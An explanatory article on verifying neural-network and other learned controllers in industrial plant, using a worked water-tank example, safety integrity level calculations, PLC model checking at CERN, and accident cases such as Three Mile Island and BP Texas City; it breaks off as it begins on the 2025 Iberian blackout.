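# Safety verification of learned controllers in critical infrastructure

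## How is industrial plant controlled, and where do learned controllers enter?

Waterworks, power stations, electricity grids and chemical works depend on automatic controllers, which adjust valves, pumps and breakers from second to second. Engineers have traditionally written the rules these controllers follow. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Safety verification means showing, by proof, testing or engineering argument, that a plant with a learned controller will not injure people or cut off a service.

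In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review from the European particle-physics laboratory, Fink, Adiego and colleagues write that a neural network can come close to optimal control without a hand-built physical model. But small changes in its input, which sensor noise can cause as easily as an attacker can, sometimes produce unexpected or unsafe outputs. The harm from a bad output depends on where in the plant the network sits and what other equipment backs it up.

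### The control loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures a physical property such as level or temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. A final element (a valve with its actuator, a pump, a breaker) carries out the correction. The plant, meaning the physical equipment and process, responds, which changes the next measurement, and the cycle repeats. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute.

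Most controllers at this level use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The output is a weighted sum of the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change, so an engineer has three weights to tune. PID control is typically implemented on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer near the equipment that runs a stored program in a loop.

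A supervisory system sits above the PLCs. On a single site it is often a distributed control system, and for scattered assets such as pipelines and water networks it is usually SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). It gathers measurements, sends setpoints to the local controllers and updates the operators' display, from which operators can also change setpoints. NIST gives examples of a SCADA centre polling every 5 seconds and every 60 seconds, which is slow compared with the local control loops.

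### The safety system

Companies install process control primarily for economic reasons, according to control-system guidance from HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and final elements, provides protection. Each of its safety functions responds to one hazardous event. When a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, the system trips, meaning it moves the plant to a safe state, for instance by shutting a valve. Engineers call an event that requires such action a demand, and grade each function's reliability by safety integrity level.

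Engineers keep the control and safety systems apart because a control failure is often what creates the demand on the safety system. If both ran on the same processor, one fault could cause the hazard and disable the protection against it. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group on functional safety, adds that separation makes the safety system easier to assess and secure, and lets engineers change control software, which they do far more often than safety software, without disturbing the trips. This last reason is stronger for learned controllers, since one retraining run can alter every weight in a network.

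Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. The oldest designs are air-gapped, with separate networks, workstations and logic, often from different suppliers. Interfaced designs add a simple data link between the two systems. Integrated designs keep the logic separate but put both systems on a shared network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both. Common designs run control and safety in the same logic unit. In 2017 the 61508 Association found that integrated designs were increasingly prevalent, while there were still few common designs.

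The separation also affects how engineers assess risk. HSE treats control system failure as one of the causes of a hazard, and does not accept a claimed failure rate for ordinary control below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The claimed rate should be based on operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. A newly trained network has no operating history, and databases of component failures provide little information about it, so even this modest claim needs some other support.

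### A worked example: one water tank

A single tank, with invented figures, is enough to make most of these matters concrete.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cross-section of the tank | 10 m² |
| Level at which it overflows | 5.0 m |
| Inflow with the inlet valve fully open | 0.5 m³/s |
| Time the valve takes to close, at a steady rate | 10 s |
| Outflow | at least 0.1 m³/s |
| High-level trip | 4.5 m |
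| Delay of the level signal | 2 s |

The ordinary controller and the trip each have a level sensor, and both signals arrive 2 s late. The controller and the trip share one inlet valve, and the trip's command takes priority. This is a weak point because neither can control the inflow if the valve jams. HSE warns designers not to assume that a control valve can also isolate a line, and a real plant might well have a second shut-off valve.

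The level h changes at the rate dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / 10. With the inlet fully open and the outflow at its minimum, the tank gains 0.4 m³/s and the water rises 4 cm/s. If the water passes 4.5 m in this condition, it climbs another 8 cm, to 4.58 m, in the 2 s before the signal reaches the trip logic. The valve then starts to close, reducing the inflow by 0.05 m³/s each second. Inflow equals outflow after 8 s, by which time the tank has gained another ½ × 0.4 × 8 = 1.6 m³, or 16 cm. If the valve closes as designed, the water peaks at 4.74 m, with 26 cm to spare.

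The same arithmetic applies at real sites. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the Buncefield depot explosion, does this calculation for a 20 m tank that fills at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. The flow takes two minutes to stop fully after a trip, which lets in 40 m³ and raises the level by 8 cm, so the trip is set at 19.92 m. An alarm that gives operators five minutes to stop the flow is set 20 cm lower. The water tank would gain 12 m in five minutes at full flow, which leaves no room for such an alarm, so its protection at full flow has to be automatic.

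### Where a learned component can sit

A learned component can do anything from printing a suggestion to shutting a valve in an emergency. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner bodies, sorts uses by level of the plant. Predictive models are typically used in the operational layers, and language models mostly in the business systems above them. For safety, it is more useful to order the uses by authority, meaning how directly an output moves equipment.

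At the lowest level of that order, the component only advises an operator. Suppose the tank stands at 3.0 m and the software, using a bad forecast of demand, recommends opening the inlet fully. The inlet stays as it is until the operator accepts the recommendation. If the operator accepts and turns to another screen, the water reaches the trip level in 37.5 s and would reach the rim in 50 s. The useful check is therefore the operator's judgement before accepting. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, which would weaken that check.

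A component can also estimate a quantity that is hard to measure. For example, a network might infer the tank's level from pump power and pipe pressure, and the rest of the system would treat the result as a measurement. If the estimate is 0.6 m too low, a loop with a setpoint of 4.0 m fills the tank towards a true level of 4.6 m, but the trip, which has its own sensor, acts at 4.5 m. If the trip uses the same estimate, it acts only when the true level is 5.1 m, after the tank has started to overflow. A component's authority is therefore only a rough guide to its danger, because an estimator that commands nothing can still defeat both control and protection. This problem is older than neural networks. HSE advises measuring as directly as possible, and cites level gauges that work from back pressure and drift when the liquid's density changes.

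Higher up, the network can serve as the plant model inside a conventional optimising controller. The standard design is model predictive control, which *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes as the prevailing industrial strategy for complex processes. At each step, the controller uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions, picks the best sequence that respects the limits, carries out the first action and then repeats the calculation. The forecasts can be wrong if, for example, engineers trained the tank's model on busy months, when outflow was 0.3 m³/s, and outflow falls to 0.1 m³/s on a quiet night. To stop the water at 4.40 m, the controller starts closing a fully open valve at a reading of 4.32 m, because the model predicts 8 cm of further rise. The true rise is 24 cm, so the water sets off the trip and peaks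 at 4.56 m. New measurements correct the starting level of each forecast, but they don't correct the outflow in the model.

A learned component that chooses setpoints has more influence but is still fairly easy to contain. It might raise the tank's target level when electricity for pumping is cheap, while a PID loop controls the valve. A target of 4.6 m would raise the water to the trip level, but a line of PLC code that rejects any setpoint above 4.2 m would block that target first. Engineers can then analyse how the conventional loop behaves at every setpoint still allowed. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design in which a learned agent sets economic schedules and a model predictive controller underneath it keeps the process within its constraints.

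Once the network commands final elements directly, that intermediate loop is gone. If the controller wrongly holds the tank's inlet open, it causes a trip and, if everything works, the level peaks at 4.74 m and no water spills. The error still places a demand on the trip. If the trip fails one time in a hundred, one demand a year means an overflow about once a century, while one a week means 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 overflows a year, or about one every two years. This is why HSE wants the designers of a trip to know in advance how often the control system will place demands on it. CISA urges caution with AI that influences control directly because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and on the tank operators would have less than a minute.

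A learned controller has the most authority inside the safety function itself, where a network might judge from several sensors whether to trip. No further safeguard acts if it gets this wrong. With the inlet fully open, a decision that comes more than 6.5 s late uses up the 26 cm of margin and the tank overflows. A needless trip also does damage, because with the inlet shut, 4.5 m of water lasts at most seven and a half minutes, after which the people downstream have none. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, does not address neural networks in this role. However, CISA's table of established and potential uses includes small pre-trained models that help to maintain a known safe state.

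### How engineers make a learned controller

One way to obtain a learned controller is to train a neural network to copy a controller that already works. Model predictive control can require solving a nonlinear optimisation at every step, which is a heavy computation for plant hardware. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how imitation learning avoids this. Engineers run the original controller over many plant states xᵢ, record its actions uᵢ, and adjust the network's weights θ until its outputs match, commonly by minimising the average of (f_θ(xᵢ) − uᵢ)². The network then replaces the original controller and computes each action with only some multiplications and additions. Kiš and Klaučo (2019) did this for a simulated stirred-tank reactor in *Neural Network Based Explicit MPC for Chemical Reactor Control*.

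The copy is close on the sampled states, but training does not guarantee that it will be close elsewhere. A statistical bound can limit the likely error, but only for states that arise in the same way as the samples. Small errors matter too. With an outflow of 0.1 m³/s, the tank holds steady when its inlet is 20% open. If a network settles on 22%, the water rises by a millimetre a second, or half a metre in a little over eight minutes, unless the network reduces the opening as the level rises. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) treats such errors near the resting point as a distinct problem and adds a separate mechanism to enforce the limits.

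Reinforcement learning needs no original to copy. The network starts with arbitrary weights and acts on a simulated plant. The simulator returns the next state and a cost, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with low cumulative cost become more likely. In the formulation that Bloor and colleagues give, training looks for the policy π, the rule from states to actions, that solves

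minimise E[ Σₜ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(xₜ ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ,

where φ is the cost of one step, X is the set of permitted states and δ is the tolerated chance of leaving it. Standard algorithms do not guarantee the constraint. Even the usual constrained versions satisfy it only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

If designers fold safety into the training objective instead, it depends on how they weight it. Suppose they award one point for each hour that the tank stands nearly full and deduct 100 for an overflow. Over 200 hours, a policy that overflows once nets 100 points, while a cautious one that earns 0.4 points an hour nets 80, so training favours the policy that overflows. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) lists reward weighting among the difficulties of a real deployment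 at a research factory, along with states that the sensors only partly reveal and dependence on simulated dynamics. Simulation is hard to avoid, because early training consists largely of mistakes that nobody wants on a working plant. But a policy trained on a simulated valve that closes in 10 s is tuned to that closing time. Training on recorded plant data is an alternative, though ordinary operating records are unlikely to contain many near-overflows.

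Whichever method engineers use, a reviewer can't check the resulting controller against written requirements by reading it, as conventional verification requires. The tank's trip is one line of logic that closes the inlet if the level exceeds 4.5 m, and a reviewer can compare that line directly with the requirement. A modest network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,481 weights and biases, none of which individually corresponds to the trip level, the valve or any other item in a requirement. If the controller was trained by imitation, the reviewer can at least compare it with the original, state by state. If it was trained by reinforcement learning, the only reference is the cost function, which ranks outcomes but does not prescribe actions.

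Requirements can still describe what the plant must never do. Fink and colleagues set out a workflow in which a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into bounds on physical quantities, and a formal methods specialist encodes those bounds in logic that a verification tool accepts. The three use different vocabularies, misunderstandings are common, and the process often takes several rounds. For the tank, the requirement is that h stays below 5.0 m at all times. To check it, an engineer must also specify how low the outflow can fall, how slowly the valve can close and how late the signal can arrive.

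## What does verifying a safety function establish?

The tank's high-level trip is a safety function under IEC 61508, the general international standard on functional safety. Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly. A safety function is a function of such a system or measure that is "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment "in respect of a specific hazardous event". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reprints these definitions. Engineers verify a safety function by showing that it meets its written requirements, which state what it must do and how reliably.

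The word "intended" refers to the purpose of the design, so a trip whose valve has rusted open still counts as a safety function. The designers also choose the safe state in advance. For the tank, they chose a closed inlet, reasoning that a tank with no inflow cannot overflow. If a contractor later connects a second supply pipe, the trip can meet its requirements by closing its own valve while the water keeps rising.

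The restriction to a specific hazardous event matters as much. The overflow trip does not protect against the tank running dry, and it can cause this by shutting the inlet. If the tank supplies a hospital, loss of water may also be a hazardous event that needs its own safety function, which may require the same valve to be open. Evidence about the overflow trip is irrelevant to that function.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete function, from sensor to valve. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of the draft third edition of IEC 61508, which assigns no final SIL to part of a function. Using a valve listed in a catalogue as suitable for SIL 2 therefore doesn't by itself make a trip SIL 2. The current edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as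 the expected date for the third.

### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from wear or degradation, as when a solenoid coil burns out or a seal swells until the valve sticks. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records from many valves give a failure rate that engineers can use in calculations. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, the software or the procedures, and disappears only when someone corrects that cause. If a programmer types 5.4 m instead of 4.5 m as the trip level, the trip fails at every demand, and so does a second PLC with the same program. Engineers worried mostly about random failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware, but their attention moved to systematic failures as software took over, according to ISO/IEC.

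IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the inference, which some engineers draw, that statistics therefore has no place in judging software. Software that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but the plant may present that input at random. Suppose the trip program mishandles the level signal only when a maintenance flag is set. The chance that the trip fails is then the chance that the flag is set when the water reaches 4.5 m. The errors of a neural network with fixed weights are also systematic, and their frequency likewise depends on the inputs it receives from the plant.

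### Detected and undetected faults

Some hardware faults can be detected at once. Many level sensors send a current between 4 and 20 mA, which on the tank would represent levels of 0 to 5 m. A broken wire gives 0 mA, which no water level can produce, so the logic can flag the fault. A sensor frozen at 12 mA is more dangerous because its reading of 2.5 m is plausible. The fault can go undetected until somebody tests the sensor or the tank overflows.

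Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. If λ_DD is the rate of dangerous detected failures and λ_DU the rate of dangerous undetected ones, then

diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU).

If a valve fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, with 60% coverage, its detected failures occur 3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and its undetected failures 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. The undetected failures matter far more because they can last for months. If a repair takes 8 hours, the detected failures disable the valve for only a fraction 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 8 = 0.000024 of the time.

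Fail-safe design makes faults move the plant towards the safe state. On the tank, a spring could push the inlet valve shut unless electric power holds it open. A cut cable, a power failure or a dead PLC output would then close the valve. The design does not protect against a broken spring or debris jamming the valve, and it is fail-safe only with respect to overflow.

Technicians carry out a proof test at set intervals to find faults that the diagnostics miss. They simulate a high level, check whether the inlet closes, and repair whatever failed. A diagnostic test must be faster, because it has to find a fault and prompt a response within the repair time that the reliability calculation assumes.

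When a diagnostic finds a fault, the safety system enters a fault state and responds as its designers specified, for instance by raising an alarm or closing the inlet. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) describe a typical diagnostic, a ready-made Siemens software block called FDBACK. Their simplified version raises an error if a command and a feedback signal stay out of their expected combination for longer than a set time, and the error remains until someone acknowledges it.

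The tank could use such a block to compare the command to close the inlet with a switch that shows whether the valve has closed. Since the valve needs 10 s to close, the engineers might allow 12 s before the block reports an error. To verify the fault state, they hold the valve open, send the command and check that the error and the alarm appear on time. A pass establishes that the system detected this fault and that the prescribed response followed, but not that the response protects anyone. If the valve jams fully open at minimum outflow, the water rises from 4.58 m when the trip sends its command to 5.06 m when the error appears, so the tank is already overflowing even though the diagnostic has worked as specified.

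### The reliability figure

IEC 61508 measures reliability in two ways, depending on how often the plant needs the function. In low-demand operation (at most one demand a year), the measure is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). If demands are more frequent or the function acts continuously, the measure is the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
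|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. The lower limits for SIL 4 are the best reliability that anyone may claim under the standard, not a minimum rate at which a function must fail. The weakest hourly requirement, 10⁻⁵, is also HSE's limit for ordinary control, so claiming a lower failure rate for a controller would put it within the SIL bands.

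The low-demand figure follows from a short derivation. Suppose a component develops dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate λ, and a proof test every T hours finds any failure and restores the component to new. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, drops back to zero at the next test and climbs again, like the teeth of a saw. Its average over one interval is

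PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2.

The trip fails if the sensor, the logic or the valve fails. When their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) are small, engineers can add them to approximate the trip's PFD, as HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* does. The calculation below for the tank's trip uses invented failure rates and a year of 8,760 hours.

| Component | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | PFD, all tests yearly | PFD, valve tested twice a year |
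|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00876 | 0.00438 |
| Level sensor | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00219 | 0.00219 |
| Logic | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Whole trip | 2.51 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0110 (SIL 1) | 0.0066 (SIL 2) |

With yearly tests, the valve accounts for 80% of the trip's probability of failure on demand. Logic hardware that never failed would lower that probability by less than half a percent, while testing the valve twice a year would move the trip from SIL 1 to SIL 2. Testing only the sensor twice a year would give 0.0099, which is also SIL 2 on paper, but the margin is about 1% and nobody knows failure rates that precisely.

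Adding a second shut-off valve helps, but less than it would if the valves failed independently, because the same debris or bad batch of seals can disable both. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) account for this with a factor β, the fraction of failures that disable both channels at once. With β at 10% and yearly tests, the pair of valves has a PFD of about 0.00096, of which 0.00088 comes from shared causes. The PFD of the whole trip falls to 0.0032, and the single sensor becomes the largest contributor.

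The calculation also assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure. In HSE's example, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and gets a full test only every four years, when the plant shuts down, so its PFD is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months catches a sticking valve or a solenoid that doesn't vent, and lowers the PFD to 0.015. Failures that this partial test misses, such as the valve not closing fully, contribute 0.014 of that, so even hourly partial tests would barely improve on quarterly ones.

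Demands also have to be rare. HSE gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much smaller than 1, so that technicians find hidden failures before a real demand occurs. A learned controller that causes a demand every week breaks this rule. Any hidden failure of the trip would then cause an overflow within days, so the tank would overflow about as often as the trip develops such a failure, which is 0.022 times a year, or once in 45 years. That is 2.51 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or SIL 1 in the hourly column of the SIL table. More frequent proof tests would hardly change the rate and would not change the SIL.

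Some failures are caused by the demand itself, such as a spring that snaps as the valve slams shut. Each demand carries a fresh risk of such a failure, so frequent demands make the problem worse. The earlier estimate of an overflow about every two years under weekly demands applies to failures of this kind. Proof tests can't find them in advance, and engineers have to estimate their probability separately.

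The trip's PFD of 0.0066 is within the SIL 2 range, but even if correct, it does not by itself make the trip a SIL 2 function. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, lists two further conditions in its guide to SIL verification. The architecture must be adequate, which depends partly on how many hardware faults it can tolerate (a trip with one valve can tolerate none). The equipment and the design process must also have enough "systematic capability", meaning protection against systematic failures.

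The PFD is a particularly poor guide to software. It measures the share of time in which a function is unable to act, and a program that runs without interruption but computes the wrong answer still counts as able to act. If the tank's trip used a neural network that misjudged one demand in five, the PFD calculation would still give 0.0110, because no hardware would have failed.

### What model checking proves about controller code

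Model checking provides the strongest available evidence against systematic errors in conventional control software. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the program and a requirement in formal logic. The model checker examines every behaviour of the model and either confirms that it meets the requirement or returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that makes the model violate it.

PLC programs suit this method because they run in a simple cycle. The PLC copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program on this fixed copy, writes the outputs and starts again. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) says that a cycle typically takes 1 to 100 ms. A model checker can allow the inputs to take any value at the start of each cycle. For the tank, the requirement would be that whenever the level input exceeds 4.5 m, the output at the end of the same cycle commands the valve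 to close.

Testing can't match this coverage. Fernández Adiego's *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN* gives the example of a program with four inputs. If each input is true or false, there are 16 combinations to test, but if each is a 16-bit integer, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take almost 600 years at a billion tests a second. A model checker uses logical formulas to reason about whole sets of values instead of trying each combination.

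CERN applied the method to the system that protects people at its Super Proton Synchrotron, a particle accelerator. The system stops the beam when it detects a hazard, such as an open door, and blocks access while the beam is running. The same program runs in the PLCs of 16 access zones, with different settings for each zone's doors and emergency handles. Changing a zone means changing its settings, so the program has to be correct for all settings.

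*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2022) checks a function that decides whether a group of interlocked zones is safe. The function may report "safe" only if the access point and all installed doors and handles in the group are in their safe positions. Its inputs and settings allow about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations. PLCverif, CERN's model-checking tool, proved the requirement for all 16 groups in 41 seconds.

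A second function, which controls the switch between beam and access modes, did not pass. The tool found one counterexample after 93 seconds, which revealed that a formula in the documentation was missing a variable. It found another after 147 seconds, which revealed an error in the program's conditions for releasing an access key. The engineers corrected that error before the system went into service. Other functions had too many inputs and settings for the tool to handle, even though the laboratory writes the tool itself.

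The successful proof covers every combination of input signals, but it does not establish that the signals are accurate. If a door switch sticks in the closed position, the program receives the same input as it would with the door shut. It therefore reports that the zone is safe even when the door is open, and the proof is still valid.

A proof is also only as good as the requirement it verifies. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that incomplete requirements were the most common discrepancy in CERN's verification projects, ahead of program bugs. In some projects, nobody had specified what should happen when hardware fails. Requirements also often omit which of two conflicting commands takes priority. Suppose one requirement for the tank is that an operator's button opens the inlet, and another is that a level above 4.5 m closes it. If the operator presses the button while the level is above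 4.5 m, the result depends on which line of the program runs last. A model checker will expose the conflict if an engineer checks both requirements, but somebody still has to decide that the high-level trip takes priority.

The model must also match the program, which is difficult when a manufacturer hides part of the code. A personnel safety system at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory, often used one such hidden block, called FDBACK. To verify the system, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote a model of the block in about 100 lines and refined it until it agreed with the manufacturer's documentation and simulator in every scenario they tried. The proof for the whole program therefore depends partly on a finite set of simulations. The researchers also acknowledge that the verification tool may contain bugs.

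Bounded model checking proves that a program is correct only for a fixed number of cycles. With a 100 ms cycle, a bound of 600 covers one minute. Suppose the tank's program counts cycles in a 16-bit variable that jumps to a negative number after 32,767, and that a negative count disables the trip. The jump comes after almost 55 minutes, so the one-minute proof does not cover it. Checking one cycle is enough for logic that keeps nothing in memory between cycles.

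K-induction removes the time limit. The tool proves that the requirement holds for the first k cycles, then that whenever it holds for k consecutive cycles, it also holds for the next one. Together, these proofs cover every cycle. PLCverif's default engine gives only bounded proofs. Dantas and colleagues report that, on programs with integer timers, k-induction in their own tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster than PLCverif's unbounded alternative. The comparison covers four small programs, each in a safe and an unsafe version, and comes from the faster tool's developers, so the gap may be quite different on real plant software.

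For a plant with a learned controller, the most useful property of these proofs is that they hold for any input. They already cover every level signal that could result from the network's effect on the water level. Engineers can therefore prove the trip logic correct without analysing the network, and the proof remains valid after every retraining as long as the trip program stays the same and runs separately. However, the proof extends only as far as the command to the valve, and most of the calculated risk lies in the valve itself.

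| Evidence | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| PFD calculation | The average chance that a random hardware failure has disabled the function when a demand comes | Realistic failure rates, proof tests that find every hidden failure, and rare demands |
| Proof test | Whether the parts under test worked on that day | Test conditions close to those of a real demand, and repairs that leave the equipment as good as new |
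| Automatic diagnostics | Faults that produce impossible or conflicting signals | A correct estimate of coverage, and a response that comes in time |
| Test of a fault state | Detection of one deliberate fault, followed by the prescribed response | Real faults that resemble the deliberate one, and a response that makes the plant safe |
| Bounded model checking | One formal requirement, for all modelled inputs over a fixed number of cycles | A complete requirement, an accurate model, a correct tool, true input signals, and no later violation |
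| Unbounded model checking | The same, for any number of cycles | A complete requirement, an accurate model, a correct tool and true input signals |

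## Why can the physical outcome differ from the reported safe state?

A proof of the tank's trip logic covers only the steps up to the command to close the inlet. Whether the water then stops below the rim depends on the valve, the pipes and the tank, which the control system monitors only through its sensors. The screen can therefore show a safe state while the tank overflows.

### From hazard to outcome

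For the trip to prevent harm, engineers must have identified the right hazard. Then a sensor must measure the level, the logic must trigger the trip, the command must go out, the valve must move and the water level must respond. Any of these steps can fail in the plant even though the control system shows no problem.

| Link | True in the control system | Meanwhile, in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The trip covers every cause of overflow in the hazard study | A corroded wall leaks once the water reaches 4.2 m, below the trip level |
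| Measurement | The level reads 4.2 m | A blocked sensor pipe hides a true level of 4.8 m |
| Logic | The program evaluates its inputs correctly | The inputs are a minute old because a data link has frozen |
| Command | The output has cut the current that holds the valve open | A short circuit from another cable keeps the current flowing |
| Movement of the valve | A switch on the actuator reads closed | The shaft has snapped, so the actuator turned and the valve did not |
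| Response of the tank | The inlet valve is shut | Water enters through a bypass pipe that somebody left open |
| Harm avoided | The level peaked at 4.74 m and is falling | The hospital downstream is about to run out of water |

In the chain from command to physical outcome, later evidence is more useful than earlier evidence. If a trustworthy gauge shows the level falling, the overflow is not happening, and it hardly matters whether the command arrived. Confirming that the command arrived does not show that any later step worked.

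### A valve that sticks at 40%

Suppose the tank's inlet is fully open, outflow is at its minimum, and the water passes 4.5 m. The trip commands the inlet valve to close, but it sticks at 40% open. The display still shows the valve as closed because the program bases the displayed status on its own command.

| Time after passing 4.5 m | Event | Level if the valve sticks | Level if the valve works |
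|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | The signal arrives and the valve starts to close | 4.58 m | 4.58 m |
| 8 s | The valve reaches 40% open | 4.73 m | 4.73 m |
| 10 s | A working valve would now balance the outflow | 4.75 m | 4.74 m |
| 12 s | A working valve would now be shut | 4.77 m | 4.73 m |
| 35 s | The tank with the stuck valve overflows | 5.00 m | 4.50 m |

During the 6 s of closing, the surplus of inflow over outflow drops from 0.4 to 0.1 m³/s, which adds 1.5 m³ of water and raises the level by 15 cm. The remaining surplus of 0.1 m³/s raises the water by 1 cm/s, so the last 27 cm take 27 s. Ten seconds after the water reaches the trip level, the two cases differ by only 1 cm, which is less than ripples on the surface might cause.

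The same fault can be harmless at another time of day. At 40% open, the valve passes 0.2 m³/s, so the level would fall on a busy afternoon when the outflow is 0.3 m³/s. A technician who tested the trip then by watching the level would conclude that it worked.

Process safety time is the time from the failure that starts a dangerous sequence to the harmful event, assuming no safety function acts. If the controller wrongly opens the inlet wide when the tank stands at 3.0 m, the process safety time is 50 s, and only 12.5 s of it remain once the water passes the trip level. The stuck valve extends those 12.5 s to 35 s because it cuts most of the flow, and any action to prevent the harm must take effect within those 35 s.

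### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly when the pressure rose but failed to close when it fell. The control-room light for the valve showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Operators relied on the light and believed the valve was shut. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, coolant escaped for more than two hours. The light had been added as a safety improvement after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

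Other readings were inconsistent with the light. BTW Media's retrospective on the control room lists hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. But more than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. Operators finally stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line.

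The emergency cooling system started automatically, but operators then cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water level was high in the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates pressure in the reactor's coolant system, and they feared that the whole coolant system was filling up. The core was actually running short of water. The Commission concluded that the emergency flow would have prevented core damage, even with the relief valve open, if operators had left it alone. A test of whether the emergency cooling system started on demand would have recorded a success.

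The crew had already drawn a similar false conclusion about the emergency pumps for the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the pumps were running, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the generators, and nobody noticed for eight minutes.

### A level that fell on the screen

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 52 m distillation tower and filled it almost to the top with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists the displayed levels alongside the true levels, which investigators calculated later. At 11:16 a.m. the screen showed 2.6 m when the liquid was at 20 m. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid had risen to 48 m, but the screen showed 2.4 m. The level transmitter was badly calibrated, but even with correct calibration it could not have shown the true level,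 because it covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom of the tower.

The tower had a separate high-level alarm for this situation. It should have sounded during the night, at 2.4 m, but never did. Operators did not know at what level it should sound, so they did not recognize its silence as a fault, and the board operator took it as confirmation that the level really had dropped. A window for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years.

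Subtracting outflow from inflow could have revealed the problem. At 10:10 a.m. about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower. The outflow meter showed 4,100, although the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even with this false figure, the surplus was almost 16,000 barrels a day, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level. But the control system showed inflow and outflow on different screens and did not calculate the difference.

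Liquid finally began to leave the tower at 12:59 p.m., and five minutes later more was leaving than entering. But the level kept rising because a furnace was heating the contents, which expanded, and the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. At 1:14 p.m. the tower overflowed into its overhead pipe. Its relief valves opened as intended and sent the liquid to a drum and stack that released it into the air. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

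In 15 of this unit's last 19 startups, including the fatal one, the liquid rose beyond the transmitter's range. A controller trained on the unit's records would have learned from the transmitter's readings instead of the true levels, and one trained to imitate the operators would have learned to overfill the tower.

### Protection that removed a grid's support

Sensors and breakers can also work correctly at the local level while the plant as a whole fails. This happened on 28 April 2025, when continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, summarises the findings of a 49-member panel. It describes the blackout as the first of its kind, caused by excess voltage.

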